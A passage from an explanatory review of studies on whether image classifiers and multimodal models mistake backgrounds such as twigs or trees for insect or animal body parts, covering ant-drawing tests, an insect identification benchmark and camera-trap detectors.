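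Spurious ImageNet tests the effect of backgrounds more directly, and networks with more varied training did better on it. But it mainly measures reliance on things that often appear alongside an object, so it doesn't show whether newer networks have become better at telling a twig from a leg.

### Models that work with both pictures and text

CLIP and multimodal language models learn from captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of classes, which might make them less dependent on a class's usual background. Agarwal and colleagues could trace only a small share of CLIP's errors on animals to the background. GPT-5 mini's description of insect legs in the test by Pahuja and colleagues may be the closest published case of a recent model mistaking background for a body part, but it is a single example.

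In *Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name* (October 2026), Su and Kreshuk tested how well such models distinguish thin body parts from one another. They generated 20,000 drawings of ants seen from above, varying the size of each part. They showed models two ants and asked which had the larger legs, bristles, antennae or mandibles (jaws), or whether the two were about the same. In a second task, they coloured one part green and asked the model to choose its name from nine options.

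| Model and release date | Comparing legs | Comparing mandibles | Naming antennae | Naming mandibles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, August 2026 | 90.5% | 38.6% | 97.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma4, April 2026 | 93.0% | 50.4% | 96.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5, February 2026 | 83.8% | 33.2% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5, August 2025 | 61.1% | 34.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.1, July 2025 | 52.6% | 34.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
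| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The models did far worse than guessing at naming mandibles because nearly all of them mistook mandibles for antennae, the answer given in 99% of errors. Both parts are thin, curved and attached to the head. When the researchers coloured the mandibles green and asked only which green region was longer, Qwen3.8's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 81.4%, so the model could compare the lengths once it didn't have to find the part by name. ChatGPT5.6-Terra, a closed model, compared mandibles correctly in 79.7% of a smaller sample without the colouring.

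Models from 2026 can thus still confuse one thin structure with another, and do so very consistently. But both structures in this test are parts of the ant, and the drawings contain no twigs, so it is uncertain whether models would make the same error with twigs. Su and Kreshuk suggest that the models give a familiar name to a part they don't recognise. Twigs are common in photographs and captions, so a model may recognise them and label them correctly. A blurred twig touching an insect's body might be harder to identify.

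*TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 multimodal models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, could name the order, family, genus and species of real insects. Separately, an entomologist reviewed the explanations that models gave for about 20 difficult photographs. Some cited features that the photograph didn't show. For example, one model correctly recognised the order of moths and butterflies but mentioned a coiled tongue, then gave hearing organs as a reason for its choice of family, though neither feature was visible.

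Those features are typical of many moths, so the model probably drew on general knowledge about moths rather than anything in the background. The background would also have contained little to misread, because the researchers chose pictures with little clutter and photographed many of the rarer insects against a white sheet. They picked the 20 or so photographs because the models had given more specific names than the expert could justify, so the examples can't show how often models invent features.

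Neither the ant drawings nor *TerraIncognita* tests whether a model mistakes twigs for limbs. Chiranjeevi and colleagues show why a model's own explanation isn't reliable evidence of this. If a model labels the beetle on twigs "mantis" and mentions long, jointed forelegs, it may have taken the twigs for legs, or it may just be listing features that mantises have. Painting out the twigs and asking the model again would give better evidence.

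### Insects and mammals in camera traps

The July 2026 study *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* used about a million images of insects surrounded by parts of a trap instead of plants. The images came from 1,801 videos recorded at grassland sites in Germany, where the insects crawled or flew through a device attached to a net. Field camera images would otherwise seem a good place to look for the error, since nobody arranges the scene.

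The study attributes its errors to other causes: the resemblance between hoverflies and wasps, low resolution, too few training images and blocked views. The classifier recognised only about one in six images of arachnids, the group that includes spiders and harvestmen, and labelled the rest as insects. It had few arachnid images to learn from, and the trap often covered part of the animal. Like a misleading twig, a hidden leg gives the classifier the wrong number of leg-like lines, but it does so by removing evidence rather than adding false evidence.

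Background errors seem to have occurred at an earlier stage, when a separate detector cut the insects out of the video frames. Some of its cut-outs contained only debris or nothing at all. The researchers removed these before training and testing the classifier, which was sensible but also excluded the pictures most likely to show debris being mistaken for an insect. They don't report how many they removed.

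*A first step towards automated species recognition from camera trap images* (Choiński, Rogowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector trained on 2,659 photographs of deer, wild boar, foxes and other animals in the Białowieża Forest, Poland. It lists trees labelled as animals among the detector's three most common problems, along with confused species and missed animals.

They don't say how often the detector mistook a tree for an animal. Averaged across species, about 12% of detections were wrong, but that includes animals assigned to the wrong species, so trees can account for only part of it. Every photograph in the dataset contained an animal. But camera traps also take many pictures of empty scenery, for instance when wind moves a branch, and those would give the detector more chances to make this mistake.

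The more likely cause here is that a trunk or stump had the colour or outline of an animal, which would be a resemblance to a whole body and not to a body part. Trees stood around nearly all the animals in the training photographs, but the researchers had drawn a box around each animal, which makes a detector less likely to learn to use the surroundings as evidence.
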